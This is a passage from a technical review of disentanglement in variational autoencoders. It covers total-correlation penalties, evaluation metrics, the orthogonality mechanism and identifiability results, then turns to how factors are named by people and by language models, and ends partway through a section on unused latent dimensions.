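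$$\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)} = \frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)}\cdot\frac{q(z)}{\prod_k q(z_k)}\cdot\frac{\prod_k q(z_k)}{\prod_k p(z_k)},$$

and average the logarithm of each ratio over the data. The result is

$$\underbrace{I(x;z)}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_k q(z_k)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_k)\,\|\,p(z_k)\big)}_{\text{dimension-wise KL}}.$$

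The mutual information measures how much the factor values reveal about which observation they came from. The total correlation measures dependence between the latent dimensions and is zero only if they are independent. For two normally distributed dimensions with correlation r, it equals $-\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2)$, which is 0.51 for a correlation of 0.8. The dimension-wise KL keeps the distribution of each dimension close to its prior.

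A β-VAE multiplies all three parts of the KL term by β: the mutual information between the input and the latents, the total correlation (a measure of dependence among the latents), and each latent's divergence from its prior. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, object that this also penalises the mutual information, which the decoder needs for a good reconstruction. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation.

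Because q(z) is an average over the whole data set, computing it at every training step would take too long. FactorVAE instead estimates the total correlation by comparing two batches of factor values. The first comes from encoding a batch of images. To make the second, the program shuffles each dimension separately across the batch, so that the value of dimension 1 from one image may sit next to the value of dimension 2 from another. This keeps the distribution of each dimension but destroys the dependence between them. An extra network, the discriminator, learns to output the probability D that a set of factor values has not been shuffled. The average of log(D/(1−D)) over the unshuffled sets estimates the total correlation. Kim and Mnih found that this estimate was consistently too low, but the true total correlation still fell during training.

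The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues has an equivalent objective, with a weight of β on the total correlation and 1 on the other two parts. It estimates q(z) from the encoder's distributions for the images in the current batch, weighted to account for the size of the data set, so it needs no discriminator. The estimate is biased but adds no settings to tune.

### Scoring disentanglement

Researchers mostly compare these methods on artificial images whose true factors are known. The most common set, dSprites, has 737,280 small black-and-white images, each showing one shape. There is one image for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions.

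Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap (MIG), which ranges from 0 to 1. For each true factor, we compute how many bits of information each latent dimension gives about it and divide by the factor's entropy, the number of bits needed to specify it completely. The factor's gap is the highest of these values minus the second highest, and MIG is the average gap over all factors.

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed three scores, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, known together as DCI. To compute them, we train a predictor of each true factor from the latent dimensions and record how important each dimension is for each prediction. Disentanglement is high if each dimension matters for only one factor. Completeness is high if each factor depends on only one dimension. Informativeness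 measures how accurate the predictions are. A dimension's disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of the shares of its importance that go to each factor, with the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. A factor's completeness score uses the same formula for the shares of its importance that go to each dimension, with the number of dimensions as the base.

Suppose the true factors are size, which has two equally likely values, and position, which has four. Size then has one bit of entropy, and position has two. The table compares three models that all allow perfect prediction of both factors.

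| What the latent dimensions track | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1: size. Dimension 2: position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dimension 1: size. Dimension 2: left or right half. Dimension 3: place within the half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Dimensions 1 and 2: both factors, in equal measure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, dimensions 2 and 3 each give one of the two bits about position, so the gap for position is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while the gap for size is 1. MIG averages these to 0.5. DCI disentanglement is still perfect, because no dimension mixes size with position. Factor splitting, the division of one broad factor into several narrower ones, therefore lowers MIG but not DCI disentanglement. A model with more latent dimensions has more room to split factors, so the choice of score can affect how small and large models compare.

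A model can also score well without learning every factor. Kim and Mnih trained a β-VAE on dSprites that tracked horizontal position, vertical position and size but ignored orientation. The model still got 100% on the score that Higgins and colleagues had used, which relies on a classifier to guess which factor was held fixed, because the classifier could recognise orientation by elimination. Kim and Mnih replaced this score with one based on the single dimension that varies least when a factor is held fixed.

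On this new score, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on dSprites and β-VAE about 0.73, at the same reconstruction error. Both could find the two positions and the size but struggled with shape and orientation. Chen and colleagues also found that, for β-TCVAE, settings with lower total correlation had higher MIG. On images of chairs, β-VAE learned a dimension for leg style that didn't have the same effect on every chair, so it had no consistent interpretation. β-TCVAE also learned dimensions for the chair's material and for the rotation of swivel-chair legs.

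These results suggest that penalising total correlation helps, but low total correlation alone can't explain how the factors separate. Kim and Mnih point out that total correlation is zero when only one dimension carries information. It is also zero for every rotation of a standard normal distribution, so if the pooled factor values match the prior, total correlation doesn't distinguish the true axes from any others.

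### How the encoder's noise fixes the axes

For each observation, a VAE's encoder outputs one mean and one standard deviation per latent dimension. The noise in different dimensions is therefore independent, and the covariance matrix of q(z|x) is diagonal. With K latent dimensions, an unrestricted covariance matrix would have K(K−1)/2 more numbers, one for each pair of dimensions, which is also the number of angles in a rotation of K factors. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, by Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, shows that restricting the matrix to be diagonal makes the objective sensitive to rotation.

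Their argument starts from the observation that a trained VAE usually either leaves a dimension unused or encodes it with little noise. Consider only the dimensions in use, and suppose the means already give good reconstructions. The noise moves the factor values slightly away from their means, and the decoder turns this into error in the output. Let $J_k$ be the k-th column of the decoder's Jacobian, which is the change in the output per unit change in dimension k. Because the noise is independent across dimensions, the expected squared error it adds is approximately

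$$\sigma_1^2\|J_1\|^2 + \sigma_2^2\|J_2\|^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2\|J_K\|^2.$$

The encoder could reduce this error by making every σ smaller, but the divergence term adds −ln σ to the loss for each dimension. If the total of these penalties is fixed, so is the product of the σs. The error is then smallest when the encoder puts less noise on the dimensions that affect the output more, so that every $\sigma_k\|J_k\|$ is equal. With two dimensions, this minimum error is $2\sigma_1\sigma_2\|J_1\|\|J_2\|$. Since $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ is fixed, the error can fall further only if the product of the column lengths, $\|J_1\|\|J_2\|$, gets smaller.

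Rotating the latent space changes the lengths of the columns but not the area of the parallelogram they span. That area equals the product of the lengths times the sine of the angle between the columns, so the product of the lengths is smallest when the columns are at right angles. The same holds in higher dimensions, with volume in place of area. The training objective therefore favours a decoder whose latent dimensions move the output in orthogonal directions.

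Rolínek and colleagues work through a linear decoder that turns two factors, u and v, into the three outputs 4u + v, −3u + v and 5u − v. The squared lengths of its columns are 50 and 3. If the product of the σs is fixed, the smallest error possible with these columns is 2√150, or about 24.5, times that product. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5, and this multiple rises to about 52.4. Because the original columns are not quite at right angles, rotating them by about 5 degrees instead would lower it to 23.2.

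In the linear case, the orthogonal directions are those of principal component analysis. For the six school subjects, the same formula gives an error of about 3.8 for the loadings on factors 1 and 2, and about 3.5 for those on factors A and B. The error is smallest for the principal components, which are about 6 degrees from A and B. A linear VAE would therefore describe the students by general ability and a leaning towards words, as Spearman might have, even if separate mathematical and verbal abilities had produced the marks.

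The argument holds only if the directions differ in strength. If two orthogonal columns have the same length, they stay orthogonal after any rotation of the two dimensions, so the objective has the same value for every rotation.

To test the mechanism, Rolínek and colleagues trained β-VAEs with a full covariance matrix instead of a diagonal one. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score, an adapted version of MIG, fell from 0.33 to 0.12. Their measure of misalignment, which is zero when the decoder's columns are orthogonal, rose from 0.76 to 1.73, close to the 1.86 of a decoder with random weights. Across repeated runs of the same β-VAE, those with better-aligned decoders tended to have higher disentanglement scores. This is good evidence that the diagonal covariance matters, although 0.33 is a low score.

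### From right angles to independent factors

Orthogonality is a geometric property, and it isn't obvious that it should make the latent dimensions correspond to separate sources of variation in the data. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, tries to close this gap. Where Rolínek and colleagues use an approximation, Allen begins with an exact condition for the best covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ of the encoder's distribution:

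$$\Sigma_x^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[J^\top J - (x - f(z))^\top H\big].$$

Here J is the decoder's Jacobian and H contains its second derivatives. The off-diagonal entries of $J^\top J$ are zero exactly when the columns of J are orthogonal. If the decoder is linear, H is zero, so a diagonal $\Sigma_x$ can be optimal only if the columns are orthogonal. With a nonlinear decoder, only the average of the whole bracket has to be diagonal.

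Allen then asks when the distribution of the decoder's outputs splits into independent one-dimensional parts, each controlled by one latent dimension. This happens if and only if two conditions hold. The columns of the Jacobian must be orthogonal everywhere, and the length of each column must not depend on the other dimensions. To see why the lengths matter, note that stretching a region spreads its probability over a larger area. When the columns are orthogonal, the probability density of an output is

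$$\frac{p(z_1)}{\|J_1\|}\cdot\frac{p(z_2)}{\|J_2\|}\cdots\frac{p(z_K)}{\|J_K\|}.$$

If $\|J_1\|$ changes with $z_2$, the part of the density that belongs to dimension 1 also depends on dimension 2. Requiring $\|J_1\|$ to stay constant as $z_2$ varies is demanding. Size and position violate this condition when the outputs are pixels, because moving a large square one step to the right changes more pixels than moving a small one.

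Allen proves that the decoder recovers the parts, up to order and sign, if the true process and the trained decoder both satisfy the conditions and produce the same distribution, and if the parts differ sufficiently from each other. This holds even with a normal prior. But the theorem recovers independent components of the data's distribution, which need not be the variables that generated the data. In the linear case, they are the principal components. Allen argues that nothing is lost, since the original axes leave no trace in the data. But a psychologist would need those axes to know whether general ability or separate abilities caused the marks.

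The difference between the average condition and the exact one also suggests why VAEs disentangle unreliably. Off-diagonal entries can cancel in the average, and the encoder's distribution covers only a small region around each observation. Allen notes in *Disentangling Disentanglement* that a diagonal covariance favors solutions where the columns are approximately orthogonal, but doesn't force them to be. A larger β widens the encoder's distributions, so they cover more of the latent space and overlap more. In Allen's experiments on dSprites with ten latent dimensions, disentanglement broadly increased with β when the covariance was diagonal, and showed no clear trend when it was full. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave both sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement.

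### An impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can learn disentangled factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. They showed that for any model with two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to transform the factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, while their joint distribution stays the same. A decoder can undo such a transformation, as it can undo a rotation, and generate exactly the same data. Any factors a method finds will therefore be entangled with those of the original model, the transformed model or both.

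We can construct such a transformation for factors with any continuous distributions by replacing each factor value with the value at the same percentile of a normal distribution, rotating the results, and converting them back through the percentiles. The theorem therefore covers even uniform factors, whose joint distribution an ordinary rotation would change. It doesn't contradict independent component analysis, because that method assumes a linear decoder, which can't undo the conversion through percentiles.

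Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models to test what happens in practice, all with ten latent dimensions and the same network architecture. They used six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, and seven artificial or simple image data sets. They trained each method on each data set with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which determine the networks' starting weights and other random choices in training.

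The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A lucky run with a bad setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. The factors an analyst finds by training a single model therefore depend considerably on the seed.

With labels, one could keep the best run. Locatello and colleagues found no way to do this without labels. Reconstruction error, the ELBO and other quantities that need no labels did not reliably identify well-disentangled models. Settings chosen on one data set did little better than chance on another. When they chose settings by a score on one seed and tried them with another seed on the same data, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set,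 and to 54.9% when the score was also different. Chance would give about 50%.

The study also found a weakness in the total-correlation penalty, which applies to factor values sampled with the encoder's noise, although people usually read the means. As the penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of the sampled values generally fell, while that of the means generally rose. The exception was a method that penalises correlation between the means directly.

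The ranking of models also depends on the score used. In this study, MIG and DCI disentanglement agreed closely, but *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of the same work, reports systematic differences between scores. Because every model had ten latent dimensions, neither paper shows whether disentanglement gets harder as K rises.

### What the architecture assumes

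The theorem and the orthogonality mechanism are compatible, because the mechanism supplies the kind of assumption the theorem requires. The theorem compares models that generate the same data without restricting the decoder or the encoder, whereas a VAE restricts its encoder to distributions with diagonal covariance. If we entangle the factors and let the decoder undo the transformation, the likelihood stays the same, but the best distribution for the encoder is generally no longer diagonal, so the ELBO gets worse.

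A preference helps only if it suits the data, which requires the true factors to change the observations in roughly orthogonal directions, as measured by the reconstruction loss. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) goes further and attributes disentanglement entirely to the data. It argues that distances between images, as measured by the reconstruction loss, happen to correspond to the factors researchers chose when they built the data sets. It also describes how to construct adversarial data sets where this correspondence fails.

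That account explains why success varies between data sets, but its claim that the algorithm doesn't matter is too strong. When Rolínek and colleagues changed only the encoder's covariance, keeping the same images and type of loss, disentanglement fell. The two accounts also overlap, because the length of a Jacobian column is a distance between slightly different outputs. The diagonal encoder favours orthogonal directions, and the data and the loss determine whether those directions match factors that a person would recognise.

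### Functional orthogonality

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* defines a concept as something that changes the observations in a direction orthogonal to the effects of all other concepts, at every point. It calls this property functional orthogonality. Concepts in this sense can be statistically dependent. For instance, hair length and gender are different concepts even though they are correlated.

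Orthogonality alone leaves some ambiguity. We can describe the position of a ball on a rectangular field by its distances along the two sides, or by its distance and direction from the centre. In both descriptions, changing one number moves the ball at right angles to changing the other. The paper's second requirement is that every value of one factor can occur with every value of the others. The distances along the sides meet this requirement, but distance and direction don't, because the largest possible distance from the centre depends on the direction. With this requirement, and a technical condition that rules out effects belonging only to several factors jointly, the paper proves that the factors are identifiable even if they depend on each other. If the factors are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed, the proof doesn't need the requirement about combinations.

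The paper also argues that total correlation cannot explain why VAEs disentangle, citing normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn data into factor values and back. Training a flow with a standard normal prior involves the same penalties on total correlation and on each dimension's departure from the prior, yet ordinary flows don't generally disentangle. They have no noisy encoder with a diagonal covariance, so nothing favours orthogonal directions.

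Researchers tested this by training 720 flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, half of them with an added penalty on non-orthogonal columns. All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the true factors. Those with it often recovered them almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were independent. The data were designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the experiment can't show how often real data satisfy them.

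They also removed the preference for orthogonality from a β-VAE by replacing its diagonal encoder distribution with one produced by a flow. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

| Model | MIG, dSprites | DCI disentanglement, dSprites | MIG, 3D Shapes | DCI disentanglement, 3D Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| FactorVAE | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
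| β-VAE with a flow encoder | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The scores fell by about half or more with a more flexible encoder. Such an encoder can match the prior better, so the scores should have risen if independence were enough. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE still scored higher than β-VAE, so a penalty on total correlation seems to help when the encoder is diagonal. The gap between β-VAE and β-TCVAE is about one standard deviation across seeds on dSprites and less than half a standard deviation on 3D Shapes.

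The same analysis explains why VAEs have trouble with dependent factors. A VAE's prior treats the factors as independent, so the objective penalises representing dependent factors accurately. Suppose mathematical and verbal ability are jointly normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. Two dimensions that track them have a total correlation of about 0.51. A model that uses their sum and difference instead avoids this part of the penalty because the two are uncorrelated, but each of its dimensions mixes both abilities.

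A model can sometimes separate factors that are statistically dependent. Chen and colleagues trained β-TCVAE on images of faces in which some combinations of the two pose angles were up to four times as common as others. The model could still separate the angles, but it did so less often than when all combinations were equally common.

Adding an orthogonality penalty to a model that allows dependent factors would avoid the conflict. But the penalty must cover every pair of latent dimensions at every point where one checks the decoder, and the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of K. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* lists enforcing orthogonality efficiently in high-dimensional settings as an open problem.

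## Who names the factors, and how much work does it take?

Training a model determines the directions of its latent axes, but someone still has to name the factors. This is usually the analyst who fitted the model, though language models now do part of the work.

### From loadings to a name

*FactorFlow* (Tuazon, Olea and Juayong, 2026) presents a program that helps analysts interpret factor models, with an example from a questionnaire about romantic relationships. One factor has large loadings on ten statements. Nine of the statements, such as "I worry about being abandoned" and "I worry about being alone", have positive loadings. The tenth, "I do not often worry about being abandoned", has a negative loading, so people who score high on the factor tend to disagree with it. An obvious first name for the factor is "fear of abandonment".

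The next step is to look for statements that don't fit the name. People who score high on this factor also tend to say that they feel bad about themselves when a partner disapproves of them and anxious when they have no partner. Someone without a partner can't be abandoned, so a broader name such as "anxiety about being loved" fits better.

So far, the name only describes the statements that suggested it. To test it as a hypothesis about unseen data, we need new statements. Suppose we add "I need compliments from my partner to feel attractive". If the broader name is right, this statement should load on the factor, whereas the narrower name gives little reason to expect that. If it doesn't load, we have to revise or drop the broader name.

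To name a dimension of a VAE, an analyst can start by comparing the cases that score highest and lowest on it. David (2025), in *Probabilistic Digital Twins of Users*, trained a VAE on the survey answers of 2,058 people and examined dimension 33, which varied most across them. People at the high end gave on average 62.9 more extreme answers, such as "strongly agree", and 73.3 fewer neutral ones than people at the low end. Both differences were large and statistically significant, though comparing only the two ends makes any difference look larger than it is across the whole group. David named the dimension "opinion strength and decisiveness".

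These tests show that the two groups answer differently, but not that the name is right. Survey researchers have long known that some people tick the ends of a scale whatever the question, and this habit would produce the same counts. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need evidence that doesn't come from rating scales, such as how quickly people choose between two products. David also warns that dimension 33 is not a privileged axis, because a rotation could spread its meaning over several dimensions.

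Some factors need an expert to name them. In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) applied factor analysis to 1,117 academic articles about COVID-19 treatments, using 1,000 word pairs as variables. An expert in this kind of text analysis studied the scores and the articles behind them, then named both ends of each of the five factors. The researchers kept three factors for their experiments.

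One end of the third factor has the short label "Statistical Rigor". Its long label describes articles that use seemingly rigorous statistics to suggest that hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin reduce deaths. A reader who saw only the short label would think better of the articles than the expert did. Readers would be unlikely to spot the problem from the word list alone, because that takes some knowledge of which treatments health authorities had rejected.

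### How the work grows

Tuazon and colleagues point out that an analyst with 7 factors and 50 observed variables has 350 loadings to look at. K factors and D variables give K times D loadings, so each extra factor in this example adds another 50. Analysts usually shorten the lists by ignoring loadings below some threshold, but every factor still needs its own label, so the labeling work grows in proportion to K.

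The work of checking that labels don't overlap can grow faster than the work of naming the factors. In the relationship questionnaire, the third factor has large loadings on six statements, and five of those also appear in the longer list for the fourth. High scorers on either factor feel nervous when a partner gets too close and tend to pull away, so someone who named each factor separately might well call both "avoidance of closeness". We can only tell them apart by comparing the two lists. Two of the shared statements, about feeling frustrated when a partner is away or unavailable, have negative loadings on the third factor and positive loadings on the fourth. The third therefore looks like a wish for distance, and the fourth like discomfort with both closeness and distance.

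With K factors there are K(K−1)/2 such comparisons. *Objectifying the Subjective* (Hingmire, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of topic labelling, gives a rough idea of the time involved. Its readers took an average of 5.5 minutes per topic, which included answering ten questions about the topic and explaining their answers, but not reading any documents. The table assumes one minute per comparison, which is only a guess.

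| Factors | Time to label all of them | Pairs to compare | Time to compare all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 39 minutes | 21 | 21 minutes |
| 21 | 1.9 hours | 210 | 3.5 hours |
| 53 | 4.9 hours | 1,378 | 23 hours |

Sparse loadings can reduce the number of comparisons. If no variable has a large loading on more than two factors, each variable links at most one pair, so 50 variables can link at most 50 pairs however many factors there are. FactorFlow draws a network of shared variables so that analysts can see which factors to compare. However, two factors can mean much the same thing without sharing any variables. For example, the network would show no link between a topic with the words "doctor" and "patient" and another with "hospital" and "nurse".

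Analysts also usually interpret more than one model. Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, analysed 2,560 short explanations in which crowdworkers judged whether government algorithms could harm society. They fitted topic models with every number of topics from 1 to 100. They then used automatic scores for coherence (whether a topic's top words belong together) and diversity (whether topics have different top words) to narrow these to three candidates, with 7, 38 and 53 topics. Because the scores did not identify a single best model, they examined all three, a total of 98 topics.

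The researchers chose the model with 53 topics because its topics were the most diverse, coherent and intelligible. They then read the top words and several typical explanations for each topic, and merged the topics by hand into 21. They dropped one topic because it mostly captured phrases like "I think that". The merged topics were less coherent than the original 53, but their coherence scores were still in the top tenth of all the models scored.

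The largest of the three models had the clearest topics, which is a small piece of evidence against the idea that more factors are always harder to read. But it had more topics than Barnett and Diakopoulos wanted to report, and they had to read all 53 to find out which belonged together. Even in the merged list, "Bias" and "Harmful Results" have the same share of explanations (9.5%) and the same average rating (2.59). Unless one row is a copying error, the two labels probably cover the same explanations.

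### Why readers choose different names

Hingmire and colleagues studied how people choose labels for topics. They fitted topic models to research papers on language processing, US Senate speeches from 2015 to 2017, and online questions about software design. They then showed each of 36 readers the 25 most probable words from each of five topics, and asked them to label each topic and explain their choice.

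The word list for one Senate topic began with "freedom" and "religious" and had "cuba", "liberty" and "war" further down. A reader who started from the first two words called it "Religious Freedom in American Government" and wondered whether "cuba" belonged there. Another reader started from the words about Cuba, war and freedom, called it "Spanish-American War", and found that the words about religion didn't fit.

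Hingmire and colleagues explain such cases by anchoring and adjustment, a mental shortcut studied since the 1970s. The reader forms a first guess from a few words that stand out, then adjusts it to fit the remaining words, often too little. Which words stand out depends on their position in the list and on what the reader knows or has recently heard about. One reader labelled a topic about Russia and other countries "Assistance" because of US aid to Ukraine since the start of Russia's war, although the speeches were from 2015 to 2017. Another labelled a topic about Zika, Ebola and women's health "African Aid", although the Zika epidemic of those years was mainly in the Americas.

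The evidence for these biases comes from the readers' own explanations, which one author sorted into themes. Hingmire and colleagues did not show the same topic with its words in different orders, so we can't tell how much word order matters. This would be easy to test, and even without a test, shuffling the words for each reader would be a simple precaution.

Readers rated each topic on ten statements, such as whether it was easy to label, and their agreement was poor or moderate for 8 of the 15 topics. Agreement ranged from 0.45 for the topic about freedom to 0.96 for one about student loans, where 1 is perfect. These figures describe the average rating of 14 readers, which is much more reliable than one reader's rating. For a single reader, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.06 for the first topic and 0.63 for the second. Single-reader reliability matters because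 many published labels come from one or two analysts.

People may disagree about what to call a topic even when it is a good one. Hingmire and colleagues argue that a list including "logic", "quantum" and "automata" can make sense to both a physicist and a linguist, who would give it different names. The difference matters when conclusions depend on the name. Hingmire and colleagues cite Hall and colleagues (2008), who labelled two topics in language research "Classical MT" and "Statistical MT" (MT stands for machine translation) without explaining how they chose the labels. Hall and colleagues concluded that the field had gone through a paradigm shift because one topic rose and the other declined. The same trends might not have supported that claim if the topics had been labelled differently.

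### Taking names from measured variables

Taeb and Chandrasekaran (2018), in *Interpreting Latent Variables in Factor Models via Convex Optimization*, avoid some of this subjectivity by tying factors to outside variables that already have names. If w is a list of such variables, the method splits the factors' total effect on the data into two parts:

$$Bz \approx Aw + Cv.$$

The first part is the effect of the named variables, and v contains the factors that remain unnamed. The table A may use only a few independent combinations of the named variables. The number of these combinations plus the number of factors in v must equal K.

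The method doesn't require choosing a rotation first, because it matches the named variables to the set of patterns that the columns of B can produce together. Rotating the factors changes the columns but not that set. The method fits many models with different penalties on the two parts, and for each number of combinations it keeps the model closest to the original factor model.

Taeb and Chandrasekaran tried this on the monthly returns of 45 large US companies from 1982 to 2016. A model with ten factors best predicted the months they had held back. They then added 13 economic variables, including the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar, government spending and the mortgage rate. The match with the original model got noticeably worse with three combinations of these variables, so they settled on two, which left the other eight factors unexplained.

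Even the two explained dimensions have no simple names. The exchange rate had the largest weight, 0.18, followed by government spending at 0.14 and growth in gross domestic product at 0.11. The weights add up to about 1, so 13 equal weights would be about 0.08 each. The two dimensions therefore blend most of the variables, and since the method identifies only the plane they span, we can't call one of them "the exchange rate". The new model also matched the original only loosely, scoring 0.40 on a measure where 0 is an exact match.

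This approach lets an analyst with many factors name them by measurement, without reading each list of words and judging what the words have in common. However, it can only find names that someone has included in the list of candidate names.

### Labels from language models

A language model can label a factor in seconds if it is given the right summary. FactorFlow lists the statements whose loadings exceed a threshold, marks each as positive or negative, and prompts a language model for a label of two to four words, a description and a justification. The prompt includes an instruction to point out conflicting themes rather than force them into one interpretation. The list omits the size of the loadings, so a statement just above the threshold counts as much as the strongest one, and changing the threshold can change the label.

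Tuazon and colleagues asked five people with statistics degrees to try the program. All five gave its charts and other outputs the top rating for helpfulness, and on average they rated the results 4.2 out of 5 for understandability. The survey did not test whether the labels were correct, which Tuazon and colleagues leave for future work.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) names factors in the test scores of language models in a similar way, based on the tasks with the highest loadings. It points out that the labels don't affect the factors or scores, but a reader who sees a factor described as a "skill" will still draw conclusions from its name.

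For image models, *LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Kanjiani and colleagues, 2024) gives latent traversals to a language model that accepts images. Each traversal is a row of five images in which one dimension goes from −3 to 3. For a model meant to disentangle its factors, the program repeats the row with another dimension set to a different value, and the prompt states that both rows show the same pattern of change. The program collects several explanations from the language model and compares them. If they differ too much, it reports "No clear explanation"; otherwise it keeps the one most similar to the rest.

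Zhu and colleagues compared the results with descriptions by three human annotators, using ROUGE-L, which scores overlap in wording from 0 to 100. For a β-TCVAE trained on faces, the language model GPT-4o scored 37.1 by itself and 55.7 with the full procedure. Without the hint about a shared pattern, the score dropped to 32.7. The annotators had seen the same hint, which may explain part of the drop. A match in wording also doesn't show that the description holds for other images.

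### Scoring a label by its predictions

A stricter test is to hide the factor's values and have someone predict them from the label. For a dimension labelled "head angle", we would show new photographs to a person or a language model, ask how far each head is turned, and compare the answers with the encoder's values. If the label is wrong or too vague, the predictions will be poor.

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to topics. An annotator reads 15 keywords and seven documents from a topic and writes a label. The annotator then rates how well each of seven other documents fits the label and ranks them. These documents are chosen to range from high to low in their share of the topic. Kendall's τ measures how closely the annotator's ranking matches the model's. It is the number of document pairs that both rank in the same order, minus the number they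 rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Seven documents make 21 pairs, so if 16 agree and 5 disagree, τ is about 0.52.

Hoyle and colleagues recruited crowdworkers to do this for 48 topics from three kinds of 50-topic model, fitted to Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills in the US Congress. On Wikipedia, LDA did better than both a neural topic model of the kind Barnett and Diakopoulos had used and a more recent method that groups similar documents. How well crowdworkers agreed depended on the subject. For LDA topics, agreement on how well documents fitted was 0.71 for Wikipedia but only 0.31 for the bills, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.80 for groups made from Wikipedia's own categories, so the task itself was clear enough.

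They then gave the same task to language models. The table shows the probability that a language model's ratings match those of the other annotators at least as well as a randomly chosen person's do.

| Language model | Wikipedia | Bills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The better models could therefore replace one crowdworker. All of them date from 2024 or 2025, and current models are much stronger, so they would probably do better.

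A single annotator, whether a person or a language model, is an unreliable judge of which topics are good. When Hoyle and colleagues used the scores to rank Wikipedia topics from best to worst, the best language model's ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, compared with 0.41 for a single person's ranking and −0.15 for a standard automatic measure based on how often the top words occur together. They note that disagreement among several people is a strong sign of a poor topic, and a language model that stands in for one person doesn't reproduce that disagreement.

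Comparisons with experts are rarer. *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025) had a legal expert label topics in rulings of the Italian Supreme Court. The labels from several language models were close to the expert's on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, and differed little from each other. But BERTScore can be high even for poor matches. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's descriptions shared almost no wording with the annotators' (ROUGE-L 3.5) but still scored 86 out of 100 on BERTScore. The full procedure raised ROUGE-L to 35.3 but BERTScore only to 90.3.

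A language model that judges another model's labels may well approve one that is slightly too general. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) found that when language models rated summaries of themes in texts, their ratings agreed more with each other than with people's. The models sometimes rated a summary as completely aligned with the text when people had noticed missing details.

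Automation reduces the human effort needed for the part of the work that grows with K. For each topic, ProxAnn prompts a language model once for the label, 7 times for the ratings and 21 times to compare documents in pairs. With five repetitions, that makes 145 prompts per topic, or 7,250 for a model with 50 topics. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders, which can have many thousands of latent units, practically have to automate labelling. But ProxAnn scores each topic separately, so two near-copies of the same topic could get the same label and both score well. Finding such duplicates still requires comparing topics with each other.

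## What does a variational autoencoder do with extra latent dimensions?

Naming factors takes longer as their number grows, but a VAE may not use all its latent dimensions. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, trained a VAE with 15 latent dimensions on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior averaged about 8 for seven of the dimensions. It averaged about 0.003 for the other eight, which therefore carry almost no information about the images and don't need names.

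*The Polarised Regime of Variational Autoencoders* (Bonheme, 2023) calls latent dimensions that carry information active and the rest passive. For a passive dimension, the encoder outputs a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 whatever the observation, and the decoder learns to ignore the random values drawn from that distribution. This is called posterior collapse, although some writers use the term only when every dimension is passive. Observations therefore provide no information about a passive dimension's value, which is an extreme form of factor indeterminacy.

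### When a dimension is worth using

For a linear VAE, we can work out when training will switch a dimension off. Suppose the data vary along some direction with variance λ, following a normal distribution, and the decoder's noise has variance σ². If no latent dimension tracks this direction, the decoder can only output the average, and the mean squared error along the direction is λ. If a dimension carries R nats of information about it (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the error can fall to $\lambda e^{-2R}$ but no lower, by a standard result in information theory. The reconstruction term divides the squared error by 2σ², and the divergence term, with its weight β, costs at least βR. Using the dimension therefore improves the objective only if

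$$\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\left(1-e^{-2R}\right) > \beta R.$$

The left side is always less than λR/σ², so the inequality can hold only if λ is greater than βσ². When it is, the best amount of information to encode is ½ ln(λ/(βσ²)). The table shows the results for two directions when the noise variance is 1.

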